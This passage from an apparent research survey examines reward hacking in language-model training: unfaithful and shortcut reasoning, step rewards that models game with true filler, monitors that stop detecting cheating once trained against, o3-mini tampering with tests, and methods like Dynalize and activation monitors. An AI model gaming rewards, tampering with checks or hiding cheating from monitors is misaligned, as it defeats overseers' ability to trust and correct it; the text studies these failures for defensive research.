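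The proof of the last result doesn't establish that a model must lose accuracy to keep its reasoning readable. Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model differs from them more and more as its error rate approaches zero, and the measured drift can grow without limit even if the reasoning stays in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the change can lie entirely in the answers, but argue that it still counts as drift, because human reasoning that used to lead to a wrong answer would now lead to a right one and so would have changed its meaning. That is a different problem from keeping the reasoning readable, which is what some developers want.

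Sullivan and Koller's experiments are more informative about when drift happens. They trained three small models on school mathematics, with an outcome reward and with worked examples, using five random seeds for each. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed the answer it was leading to. For Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, the reasoning was harder to follow after training with an outcome reward, even among models of similar accuracy. For Qwen2.5-1.5B there was almost no difference. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering, whereas the other two had to learn to solve them. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift comes from learning new tasks, though three small models and one dataset are weak evidence for this.

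They did not test whether limiting drift reduces accuracy. DeepSeek accepted a slight drop in performance when it added its language reward, which is more direct evidence that such limits can reduce performance. It also suggests that the reduction can be small when the aim is to keep reasoning in one language.

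## Penalising reasoning that does not support the answer

A response can follow every instruction and reach the right answer even though its reasoning does not support that answer. Response C in the example with four correct answers was a guess, with steps invented to lead up to it. Penalising responses like C requires a detector that separates good reasoning from bad. In Countdown-Code, comparing files was enough to catch every cheat, but most reasoning cannot be checked so exactly, and some faults do not show in the text.

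### What a reader can detect

Suppose a model reads a short article and has to say which of two film directors was born first. It picks the right one, but its reasoning could be spurious in any of these ways:

- It made a lucky guess, naming a director without comparing the dates.
- It took a step that the evidence does not support. For instance, it gives a birth year as 1931 when the article gives 1921, and the mistake happens not to change the answer.
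- It gave a sound-looking account that did not produce the answer. It quotes both dates correctly and compares them, but it knew the answer from earlier training and would have given it whatever the article stated.

A reader can detect an unsupported step by checking it against the article. They can also detect a lucky guess if the response shows it, or if the steps that cover it up contain a fault. They cannot tell from the text that a sound-looking account did not produce the answer, because it reads exactly like one that did. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) calls support by the source "context faithfulness" and a match with the model's actual reasoning "process faithfulness", and points out that a step can have either without the other.

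Researchers can test whether the reasoning produced the answer by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, did this with models that answer questions about images. They began the model's reasoning with a false statement about the image and let the model continue. In many cases the model still answered correctly although its reasoning pointed to a different answer, so the answer can't have followed from the reasoning. The models that best withstood the false statements were those whose reasoning and answers disagreed most often.

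A test like this needs extra runs of the model for every response, so using it as a detector during training takes a lot of compute. Most penalties therefore target only what a reader could detect in the text.

### How often a right answer comes from a shortcut

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. A panel of language models looked for solutions that replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or recall. In one example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulphate and checked that it fitted, but did not calculate the percentages for the carbonate (87%) and the nitrate (77%), which would have ruled them out.

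Among answers marked correct, the share that came from shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest model in the audit. It was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Shortcuts were more common on harder problems. Among all solutions, right or wrong, shortcuts accounted for 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions.

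The panel was an imperfect detector. On 300 solutions that PhD-level experts had also judged, it missed 39% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds, because the panel flagged fewer of these solutions than the experts did. But with those error rates, false alarms outnumber misses once fewer than about 30% of solutions are shortcuts, so the bound is less secure at the low end of the range. (A correction they made with an earlier detector did raise the estimates for three strong models.)

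Some of the flagged solutions are sound. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root of that number to estimate the size of the primes, tested nearby numbers for primality and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory the problem is meant to test. However, a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer. Penalising every such shortcut would therefore discourage some valid reasoning.

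Checking individual steps for errors is no substitute for checking whether the reasoning supports the answer, because a model can carry out a numerical search without error when the problem calls for a derivation. Ren and colleagues tried a step checker on correct answers. It flagged 85.3% of the 109 that came from shortcuts, but also 53.0% of the 117 that did not. The effect of a penalty depends on the gap between those two rates, which is 32 percentage points. The panel's gap on the expert-judged sample was 44 points, even though the panel caught fewer shortcuts.

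Ren and colleagues conjecture that models take shortcuts because an outcome reward depends only on matching the answer key. Guessing and checking therefore always has a better chance of reward than giving up, and a correct guess receives the same reward as a derivation. This is true when the reward is 1 or 0, but they did not train a model to test whether it explains the behaviour they found, and they do not claim causality. Comparing successive versions of released models is also inconclusive, since the share of shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 but rose from 20.4% to 35.2% between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

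If models guess because the reward never gives credit for giving up, letting them give up should help. Ren and colleagues tried this with a prompt, without any training. They asked three models for a proper derivation and allowed them to reply that they could not solve the problem rigorously. Shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 12.6% of solutions. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 39.8%, but the share of solutions that were both correct and free of shortcuts hardly changed (34.7% before, 35.1% after). A stricter prompt cut shortcuts to 6.9% but also lowered the share of correct, shortcut-free solutions to 31.3%.

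### Crediting only the supported steps

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models with a reward that makes refusing to answer worthwhile and a check on each reasoning step. The models answer questions that require facts from several documents. Each training question comes with a list of the facts it needs, and a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, checks whether each sentence of the reasoning is based on those facts.

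Reasoning can be sound or unsound and the answer right or wrong, which gives four combinations. The table shows how training affects each combination when a group contains both right and wrong answers.

| Reasoning | Answer | Outcome reward | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Right | Encourages it | Encourages it |
| Unsupported (a lucky guess) | Right | Encourages it | Leaves it alone |
| Supported (a slip at the end) | Wrong | Discourages it | Leaves it alone |
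| Unsupported | Wrong | Discourages it | Discourages it |

FaithRL penalises unsupported reasoning steps by multiplying each step's advantage by 1 or 0. In a response that scored above the group's average, supported steps keep their advantage and unsupported ones get zero. In a response that scored below average, unsupported steps keep their negative advantage and supported ones get zero. Plain GRPO doesn't distinguish between supported and unsupported steps.

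The method stops rewarding lucky guesses but does not penalise them. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero and multiplying them changes nothing, so A and C from the earlier example would still tie. A penalty for invented steps would separate them, but it would also do more damage whenever the detector was wrong.

The reward for the final answer depends on how well the model did before training. If it got a share x of the questions right and a share y wrong, a right answer now earns y, a wrong one loses x, and refusing an answerable question earns 0. Some questions are unanswerable because a necessary document is missing, and refusing those counts as right. On the benchmark that Gui and colleagues used for training, Qwen2.5-7B started with 59.2% right and 16.3% wrong. With those rates, trying to answer an answerable question beats refusing only if the chance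 of success, q, satisfies

0.163 × q > 0.592 × (1 − q)

which means q has to exceed 78%. Under a reward of 1 or 0, any chance of success is worth taking.

The table gives averages over three benchmarks. The remaining responses are refusals of answerable questions.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% / 16.2% | 62.3% / 30.4% |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 82.8% / 14.4% | 80.7% / 16.1% |
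| FaithRL | 82.4% / 7.3% | 84.3% / 9.8% |

FaithRL roughly halved the wrong answers with Qwen and cut them by well over a third with Llama. But the averages count correct refusals as right, so they don't show that FaithRL got fewer answerable questions right than GRPO on all three benchmarks with both models. The largest gap was on MuSiQue with Qwen, where FaithRL got 54.2% of answerable questions right and GRPO got 65.9%.

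Most of the reduction in wrong answers came from the reward for the final answer. With Qwen, that reward alone cut wrong answers from 14.4% to 8.8%. Adding the check on each step lowered that to 7.3% and raised the share of right answers from 79.8% to 82.4%.

Training with FaithRL raised the share of supported steps in Qwen's reasoning from 51.4% to 82.5%, while GRPO did not meaningfully improve it. If the training checker also produced these figures, as seems likely, part of the rise could come from the model learning to satisfy the checker. Gui and colleagues also tested the models on mathematics, which was not in the training data, and compared each step with a reference solution. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 79.5% of the steps in correct answers were supported after FaithRL, compared with 72.7% after GRPO. Accuracy was 86.9% after FaithRL and 72.3% after GRPO. The mathematics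 results are better evidence of a real improvement, although a valid step that the reference solution doesn't use could count as unsupported.

FaithRL took only 13.7% more computing time than GRPO. A bigger obstacle is that it needs a list of the necessary facts for every training question, which most datasets don't have.

### True sentences that add nothing

In FaithRL, a supported step earns no points of its own, so a response can't raise its reward by including more of them. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, did give each sentence its own reward, and had to deal with the consequences. (They also call their method FaithRL, but it works differently.)

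The researchers wanted to penalise unsupported sentences even in responses with a correct answer, because the same misreading can lead to a wrong answer elsewhere. To show this, they had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on unsupported sentences from such responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these questions. This figure overstates the danger, because GPT-5.2 wrote five candidate questions each time and the researchers kept the one that caused the most errors.

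Nie and colleagues trained three small models to answer questions about a passage. If the answer was wrong, every token of the response got a reward of −1. If it was right, each sentence of the reasoning got +1 when a detector found that the passage supported it and −1 when it did not. On 200 responses that people had labelled, the detector caught about 83% of the unsupported reasoning, and about 86% of its flags were correct.

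The models began to write sentences that were true but useless. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, one model repeatedly restated who had directed each film, often adding that this "aligns with" the information provided. It quoted both directors' birth dates but never compared them. Such padding is safe under this reward because a restated fact reliably earns +1, while a new inference might earn −1.

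Nie and colleagues responded by penalising near-duplicate sentences. Their first version compared each sentence with all the earlier ones and penalised it for every close match. In long responses these penalties added up, even for useful sentences that were merely on the same subject. In the version they kept, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity is above 0.9, the new sentence loses 0.2 the first time the reasoning returns to that earlier sentence, 0.4 the second time, and so on. The combined score for support and novelty can't fall below zero, so repeating a true sentence scores 0.8, then 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and finally zero.

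By this arithmetic, some padding is still worth writing, such as the first two repeats when the group's average reward is 0.5. The count also restarts if a sentence is closest to the latest paraphrase instead of the original. In a chain of such paraphrases, each sentence would lose only 0.2, however long the chain became.

A second penalty targets repeated sequences of words. It applies to the whole response when the share of repeated sequences in it passes a threshold, and it can make a sentence's reward negative. Nie and colleagues also changed how the model samples its responses. When the detector finds an unsupported sentence, the procedure cuts off the reasoning just before it and has the model continue from there, so that training can compare the new continuation with the original.

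The table shows the DeepSeek model's results when one part was left out at a time. The accuracy score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Version | Answers supported by the passage | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Without the near-duplicate penalty | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| Without the repeated-words penalty | 74.1% | 54.7 |
| Without the new continuations | 67.2% | 54.3 |

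Both penalties helped, but Nie and colleagues don't report how much padding was left after training, so it is unclear whether the penalties were enough. The near-duplicate detector's trigger rate during training ranged from 9.8% to 15.5%, depending on the model. These overall rates don't show whether padding became rarer as training went on.

The effect on unsupported sentences is clearer. According to a separate judge, their share in the DeepSeek model's correct responses to questions about news articles fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. Padding responses with true filler sentences could produce the same fall by increasing the total. But Nie and colleagues also found that the unsupported share fell from 19.3% to 5.0% among the sentences that mattered most to the answer, which they identified by masking sentences and measuring how much less likely the rest of the response became. Filler should have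 little effect on this figure, so the reasoning itself probably improved.

This is a clear case of what Xu means by reactive penalties. The reward for supported sentences created a new failure, the developers noticed it and wrote a penalty for it, and the first version of that penalty also needed correcting.

### Learning to score each step

A process reward can also come from a model trained on labelled examples of good and bad steps. Pham and colleagues collected reasoning from ten models, had three language models label each step as supported or unsupported by the source, and trained reward models on the cases where the labels agreed best. They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, either with a reward for the answer alone (the task reward) or with the process reward added. The table shows the average faithfulness of the steps, scored by another Qwen model.

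| Model | Before training | Task reward alone | With process reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |

The task reward alone made the reasoning of the smallest and largest models less faithful, while the 4B model hardly changed. Adding the process reward, which rewards faithful steps, gave the highest faithfulness at every size. In these experiments, it also improved the answers. For the 1.7B model, the answer score on logic questions rose from 53.5 with the task reward alone to 56.0, and the score on questions about documents rose from 39.1 to 40.1.

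The Qwen model that produced the faithfulness scores had also labelled training data for the reward model, so part of the gain may reflect how well the trained models learned what that Qwen model rates highly. A Gemma model gave similar scores for the 1.7B model (68.2, 64.8 and 74.1), but a Gemma model had also labelled some of that data. Because the faithfulness score is an average over steps, it would also rise if the models padded their reasoning with true sentences, as Nie and colleagues' models did.

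### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

Another approach checks only whether the reasoning and the answer agree. Zhao and colleagues used an outcome reward to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about images, and found that accuracy rose while the reasoning and the answers agreed less and less. When they added a reward for agreement, the reasoning and the answers matched again.

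In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to make the model resist misleading text by adding a caption or an opening line of reasoning, sometimes true and sometimes false, to 40% of the training questions. The model became much better at ignoring misleading captions, but its reasoning still drifted away from its answers. When they combined these altered questions with the reward for agreement, training became unstable and could collapse onto shortcuts, and the model gained little resistance to misleading text. These problems arose from the combination, so they don't show that a reward for agreement fails on its own.

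However, even on its own, a reward for agreement between reasoning and answer does little to prevent spurious reasoning. A model can earn this reward by basing its answer on its reasoning, or by writing reasoning to fit an answer it already has. C's invented steps lead to its guess, so C would earn the full reward and tie with A again.

### Penalising what a monitor finds in the reasoning

Some developers use a second model, called a monitor, to check the model's reasoning for signs of cheating, and subtract a penalty from the reward when it finds them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that after training with such a penalty, some cheating remained and the monitor mostly stopped detecting it (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*).

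A monitor becomes less useful as a measure once developers train a model against it, because fewer flags may mean either that the model cheats less or that the monitor misses more cheating. The same applies to step checkers and process reward models, which is a reason to keep at least one detector out of training.

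## Finding new failures and adding penalties during training

Nie and colleagues noticed the padding that their step reward had caused, wrote a penalty for it, and then had to rewrite the penalty. Such fixes take time, and the next model may already be in training before they are ready. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI removed a reward signal that favoured these creatures and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the same habit as soon as they began testing it.

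Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten this delay in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In their method, Dynalize, a language model looks for new failures and writes penalties for them during training.

### How Dynalize works

Dynalize is for tasks without an answer key, where the main reward comes from a learned reward model trained on people's preferences. Baldo and colleagues tested it on counselling, where the model writes the next reply to a patient, and on short stories. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The penalties work like this:

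1. Every five steps, a large language model called the proposer reads 32 of the 512 responses from the previous step, two from each of 16 groups. It also sees their reward-model scores and the penalties already in force.
2. The proposer looks for a bad habit among the responses that scored above their group's average, since training already discourages the others. If it finds one, it writes a penalty with a short description that a judge can check on a single response.
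3. The procedure discards the new penalty unless the habit appears in at least two groups. It also discards any penalty that repeats an active one. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
4. A smaller language model, the judge, checks every response against the whole list, and each habit it finds costs 0.5:

   training reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

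5. If no sampled response triggers a penalty in a given step, the procedure drops that penalty from the list.

The proposer runs in the background, so training doesn't wait for it. Baldo and colleagues subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, so the penalty's weight of 0.5 can't cancel out as it can under standard GRPO. A penalised habit still increases the total reward if it raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. The researchers used the same weight for both tasks, although average scores late in training were about 1 for counselling and about 12 for stories. The penalty may have been much milder in one task than in the other.

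### Better scores for longer

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with and without the penalties. They tested checkpoints on MindEval, which scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and on EQ-Bench, which scores creative writing from 0 to 100.

| Training | Counselling: best checkpoint | Counselling: final | Writing: best checkpoint | Writing: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
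| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When training used the reward model alone, the measured reward kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Dynalize's final model beat the best checkpoint from that run in both tasks, so stopping that run early would not have given the same result. Dynalize's scores also fell slightly from their peak, but some drop is expected when the peak is the best of many noisy measurements.

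The comparison is based on one run per method in each task. GLM 5.2 was both the proposer and the benchmark judge, which could favour a method that removes whatever GLM 5.2 rates poorly. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models rate the same conversations. Near the end of training, these ratings also put Dynalize ahead, by 0.46 and 0.64 points, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's ratings. Baldo and colleagues report no such check for the stories.

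### Which habits disappeared

When training used only the reward model's score, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning passages that named the online forum the writing prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

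With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty covered it. The penalty whose description mentions "Okay, so" was added at step 47, so checking every five steps did not catch the habit within five steps.

Dynalize found 20 habits in counselling and 15 in stories. In counselling, the most common habits became much rarer but never vanished, including asking several questions at once, opening with filler, and crediting patients with insights they had not expressed. Rarer habits that the proposer found late in training, such as breaking up sentences with dashes or promising that an exercise would be no burden, disappeared within a few steps. The list of penalties tended to grow because the persistent habits kept theirs while the proposer added new ones.

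At the end of training with Dynalize, counselling replies triggered fewer than two of the listed penalties on average, compared with more than four after training with the reward model alone. The number had almost tripled during training with the reward model alone, which implies that it began at around one and a half. Dynalize therefore seems mainly to have kept these habits near their starting level rather than removed them.

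At least one dropped penalty had to be added again. In story-writing, Dynalize added a penalty for excessive length at step 25 and again at step 45. In counselling, no penalty was added twice under the same name, but the proposer wrote five separate penalties for explaining a technique or symptom at unnecessary length, at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177. Dynalize is supposed to reject a penalty that repeats an active one, so either the earlier penalties had lapsed or the check failed to catch reworded repeats. If the check failed, several penalties could each subtract 0.5 for the same paragraph of explanation.

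Dynalize's rule for dropping penalties makes it likely that some habits will return. If a habit appears in one response in a thousand, a batch of 512 responses will contain no example of it about 60% of the time. Dynalize can then drop the penalty even though the model still has the habit.

### Retraining the reward model

An alternative to adding more penalties is to correct the reward model, which Baldo and colleagues tried for counselling. They paired high-scoring replies that triggered no penalty with replies to the same prompt that triggered at least one. This gave them about 15,000 new examples to add to the original 30,000 or so.

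The retrained reward model predicted human preferences about as well as before (78.6% accuracy, up from 78.5%), and it still allowed reward hacking. When it was the only source of reward, the MindEval score again rose and then fell. Results were again better when Dynalize was added.

Baldo and colleagues describe the 15 habits found with the new reward model as mostly different from the earlier ones, but judging by the published descriptions, about half closely resemble earlier habits, including stacked questions and long restatements of what the patient just said. One of the new habits was ending a conversation with a single curt word, such as "Night." Many of the original penalties targeted surplus text, so training on the new examples may have made the reward model overvalue brevity.

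In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases, such as a preference for the style of particular models.

### What the proposer is unlikely to see

Dynalize can penalise only what appears in the proposer's sample. Suppose a habit is spread evenly over all prompts. If 10% of responses have it, it has about an 84% chance of appearing in at least two of the 16 groups sampled at a single check. If 1% have it, the chance is about 4%. If 0.1% have it, the chance that it appears in at least two groups at least once during the 40 checks of a 200-step run is roughly 2%.

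Missing a rare verbal habit does little harm, but even one reply in a thousand could be far too many if it gives a patient dangerous advice. A larger sample would help, but there are also theoretical reasons to expect new failures however carefully the proposer reads.

### Blocked strategies and their neighbours

In Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that penalising a bad behaviour often leads to a very similar one. He imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness and which plans to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and when the AI becomes more capable, it plans to use cocaine instead. They ban every known drug, and it tries to invent a new one. After further bans, it plans to pay people to administer the heroin. Each plan changes just enough to avoid the latest penalty, because similar plans score well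 for the same reason the first one did.

The argument applies only when the AI is searching for whatever scores best, there are too many options for the designers to list, and the designers can't state exactly what they want. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where anyone can list all the squares, or to the Countdown-Code puzzles, where comparing files catches every possible cheat. Counselling and story-writing meet all three conditions.

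Unlike the AI in this story, however, GRPO doesn't plan its search. It can only reinforce responses that the model already writes some of the time. When a penalty means that a habit no longer raises the reward, training shifts towards whichever sampled responses now score best. These may have a similar habit, or they may simply be better.

The results from Dynalize fit both possibilities. The five penalties for unnecessary explanation seem to target a series of closely related habits. But the benchmark scores did not fall as they did without penalties, which they should have if every blocked habit had been replaced by an equally harmful one. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, a penalty for tampering with the puzzle files even reduced a different kind of cheating on other programming problems.

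In a comment below Yudkowsky's page, someone called Paul agrees with the basic argument but doubts that anyone will build a system that maximises one thing and rules out bad solutions with ad hoc penalties, because the approach looks "totally doomed". Dynalize is a system of this kind, and it worked for 200 steps. But that is a weak test of Yudkowsky's worry, which is about AI systems that keep gaining new options as they become more capable.

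### Qualities the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse what happens when a reward covers only some of the things people value. One example is a recommender system with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. They define the total value to people as the sum of the four attributes, and represent limited resources by capping the sum of their squares at 100.

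The best balance gives each attribute a value of 5, for a total of 20. Suppose the reward covers only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The optimiser then raises those two to about 7.1 each and drives the other two to zero, because resources spent on them earn no reward. The total falls to about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can become arbitrarily large if the following conditions hold:

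- The optimiser keeps going until the measured reward is as high as it can get.
- Pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is typical when each further gain is worth less or costs more.
- At least one attribute missing from the reward can fall far enough to outweigh the gains.

Language-model training only partly meets these conditions. It usually stops long before the measured reward reaches its maximum, and an attribute gets worse only if preserving it would reduce the reward. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, for example, training a model on mathematics alone barely changed how well it followed instructions, probably because following an instruction such as leaving out commas doesn't interfere much with getting the right answer.

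In counselling, some qualities did seem to compete with the reward. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training on the reward model alone, the MindEval score for natural, unformulaic communication fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54. A developer can use the theorem to decide what to monitor, starting with valued qualities that can be preserved only at a lower reward.

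### Rewards that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is completely safe to optimise a measured reward. They call a measured reward and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, raising the measured reward never lowers the true one.

Getting the order of the responses right isn't enough. In the example with four correct answers, the penalties gave the sound answer A a score of 1, the overlong answer B 0.9 and the answer with invented steps, C, 0.7. Suppose their true values are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. The measured reward ranks the three answers correctly, but it still misranks some mixtures of them:

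| Policy | Measured reward | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes A | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| Writes A 75% of the time and C 25% | 0.925 | 0.8 |
| Always writes B | 0.900 | 0.9 |

Moving from the last policy to the middle one raises the measured reward and lowers the true value. To rule out every such case, the penalty for C would have to be exactly eight times the penalty for B, as it is in the true values, instead of three times. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a policy can mix behaviours in any proportion, as a language model can, the only unhackable rewards are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same score. Considering only policies that already score well does not avoid the problem. But other unhackable rewards always exist for a finite set of distinct policies, such as always A, always B and always C.

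Skalse and colleagues say this standard is arguably too strict, and they stress that a hackable reward is "far from a guarantee of hacking". In the example, a policy within 0.01 of the best measured reward is always within about 0.027 of the best true value, so training that gets close to the optimum does little harm.

That reassurance no longer holds if the detector misses C's invented steps. Always writing C then gets the same training reward as the best policy, although its true value is only 0.2.

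### Why an incomplete list may be enough

These arguments don't show that a developer needs a complete list before training begins. It may be enough to find each failure before it does much damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this, in which every period of training improves the true outcome if the designers keep changing the reward to cover the attributes that currently matter most and the optimiser changes little between updates. The guarantee holds until the most important attributes all matter equally and the reward leaves out at least one of them. It also assumes that the optimiser never wastes resources.

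Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, support the same idea with a method that corrects a hand-written reward. They train a policy, collect preferences between its behaviour and that of a reference policy, adjust the reward to fit those preferences, and repeat. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the preferences contain no errors and cover every pair of behaviours the two policies can produce.

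In four simulated tasks, including traffic control and insulin dosing, this method matched or beat every alternative by the end of training. But the insulin controller eventually got worse when it was trained for longer on the finished reward, so frequent repairs may protect a policy only while they continue.

Dynalize is the best evidence that the approach can work for language models. It kept quality higher for longer in two tasks where nobody could fully define a good response. But it doesn't meet the conditions of either proof. Its proposer has to guess which habits matter, and one such habit spread for more than 40 steps before a penalty covered it.

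Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that Dynalize can't prevent a behaviour before it appears. It is therefore still reactive in Xu's sense, though much faster than a human developer. *DR Tulu* (2025), an earlier method that updates a judge's criteria during training, is also reactive. Its negative rules target reward hacking already detected in training, although the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes the method as proactive. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find exploitable flaws in the criteria before training starts.

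### Preparing a detector in advance

Another way to act earlier is to train a monitor to detect a failure the model doesn't have yet. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tested this on GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never cheated on their programming tasks before reinforcement learning. They had another language model write examples of cheating, of considering a cheat but rejecting it, and of honest work. They passed these texts through GPT-OSS-20B and trained the monitor on the resulting internal activations.

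The monitor did not change while reinforcement learning made cheating common. Among 553 responses from the later model, it flagged every response labelled as cheating and 14 others, ten of which contained reasoning related to cheating. It also separated cheating passages from the rest almost perfectly, scoring 0.995 where guessing would score 0.5. In a related analysis, the model's internal activity on average began shifting towards patterns associated with cheating shortly before the first passage labelled as cheating.

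Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty based on the monitor. Cheating stayed low in all three runs, even after twice the original number of steps, and the models solved more problems honestly than those trained without the penalty. A simpler probe trained on the same examples suppressed cheating about as well.

This gives earlier protection than Dynalize because the penalty applies from the first step. But the designers still have to know which failure to expect. The example texts depicted cheating in the same programming environment, which may explain why these detectors worked. Wong and colleagues tested ordinary probes trained on material from other settings, and those often failed. The study also covers only one model and one kind of failure. A monitor like this would not have revealed that a story-writing model was about to start overusing the word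 "galactic". It seems better suited to serious failures that developers can foresee and that are too rare for Dynalize's proposer to detect.

How developers use the monitor also matters. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model directly to lower the monitor's score, adjusting the model's weights through the monitor. By the end, the monitor no longer flagged known examples of cheating when the researchers ran them through the trained model. When the monitor only changed the reward, it still caught nearly all of them.

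## Whether penalties can make a policy stable

The second half of Xu's claim, that penalties don't guarantee a stable policy, rests on theorems about the best policy for a given reward, meaning the one that earns the most of that reward.

### From a small change in the reward to a jump in behaviour

Xu treats writing as a series of choices. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A token's value is the total reward the model would earn by choosing it and then continuing as well as possible. A discount γ, below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The argument then has four steps:

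1. The best achievable values change smoothly. If no reward changes by more than ε, no value changes by more than ε / (1 − γ). With a discount of 0.9 and a reward change of 0.01, the limit is 0.1.
2. The set of best tokens can shrink abruptly. When several tokens tie, a tiny change in the reward can leave some of them slightly behind, and they drop out of the set. A token that was clearly worse can't join the set after a tiny change.
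3. A unique best token gives continuity. If every state has exactly one best token, and this stays true for all nearby rewards, the best policy changes continuously with the reward. Tokens are separate items with nothing in between, so in practice a small enough change leaves the best policy exactly as it was.
4. A tie gives a jump. If two tokens tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the only best choice.

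To prove the last step, Xu raises the value of one tied token by a small amount, then finds the reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by less than twice the amount added, so it can be made arbitrarily close to the original.

If only the finished response earns a reward, the discount isn't needed. Changing the final score by at most ε changes the total by at most ε, however long the response is. We can then treat a whole response as a single choice, which makes the jump easy to see with just two responses:

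| Score of first response | Score of second response | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1 | Always writes the first |
| 1 | 1 | Any mixture of the two |
| 1 | 1.01 | Always writes the second |

A gap of 0.0001 would have the same effect as 0.01. If the policy splits its probability evenly during a tie, breaking a tie between two answers moves half the probability to the winner. With the four tied answers A, B, C and D, it moves three quarters.

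### Why small penalties can work

Xu uses the same framework to show how an outcome reward fails. The true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. Suppose a policy is optimal for the training reward, but in some situation it reaches, some choice would do equally well under the training reward and better than the policy's average under the missing part. The policy is then strictly worse than the best policy for the true reward. For example, suppose A and C both earn 1 in training, and the missing part is 0 for A and −0.8 for C because of C's invented steps. A policy that writes each of them half the time has a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.6. Writing A every time would keep the measured reward at 1 and raise the true reward to 1.

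This "clever slacker" result shows that such a policy falls short, but not that training produces one. In the experiment by Fu and colleagues, instruction adherence fell during mathematics training. The tie explains why the reward did not stop the fall, but not what caused it. Wei and colleagues saw almost no fall after similar training, and a tie is compatible with that result too.

In some of the failures Xu discusses, bad behaviour gets strictly more reward than good behaviour, rather than tying with it. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, attempted to cheat on nearly 80% of coding tasks when the grader couldn't detect tampering with the tests. When the model can't solve a problem, cheating gets more reward than honest work. A tiny penalty wouldn't change that, and developers need the break-even calculation to find one that would.

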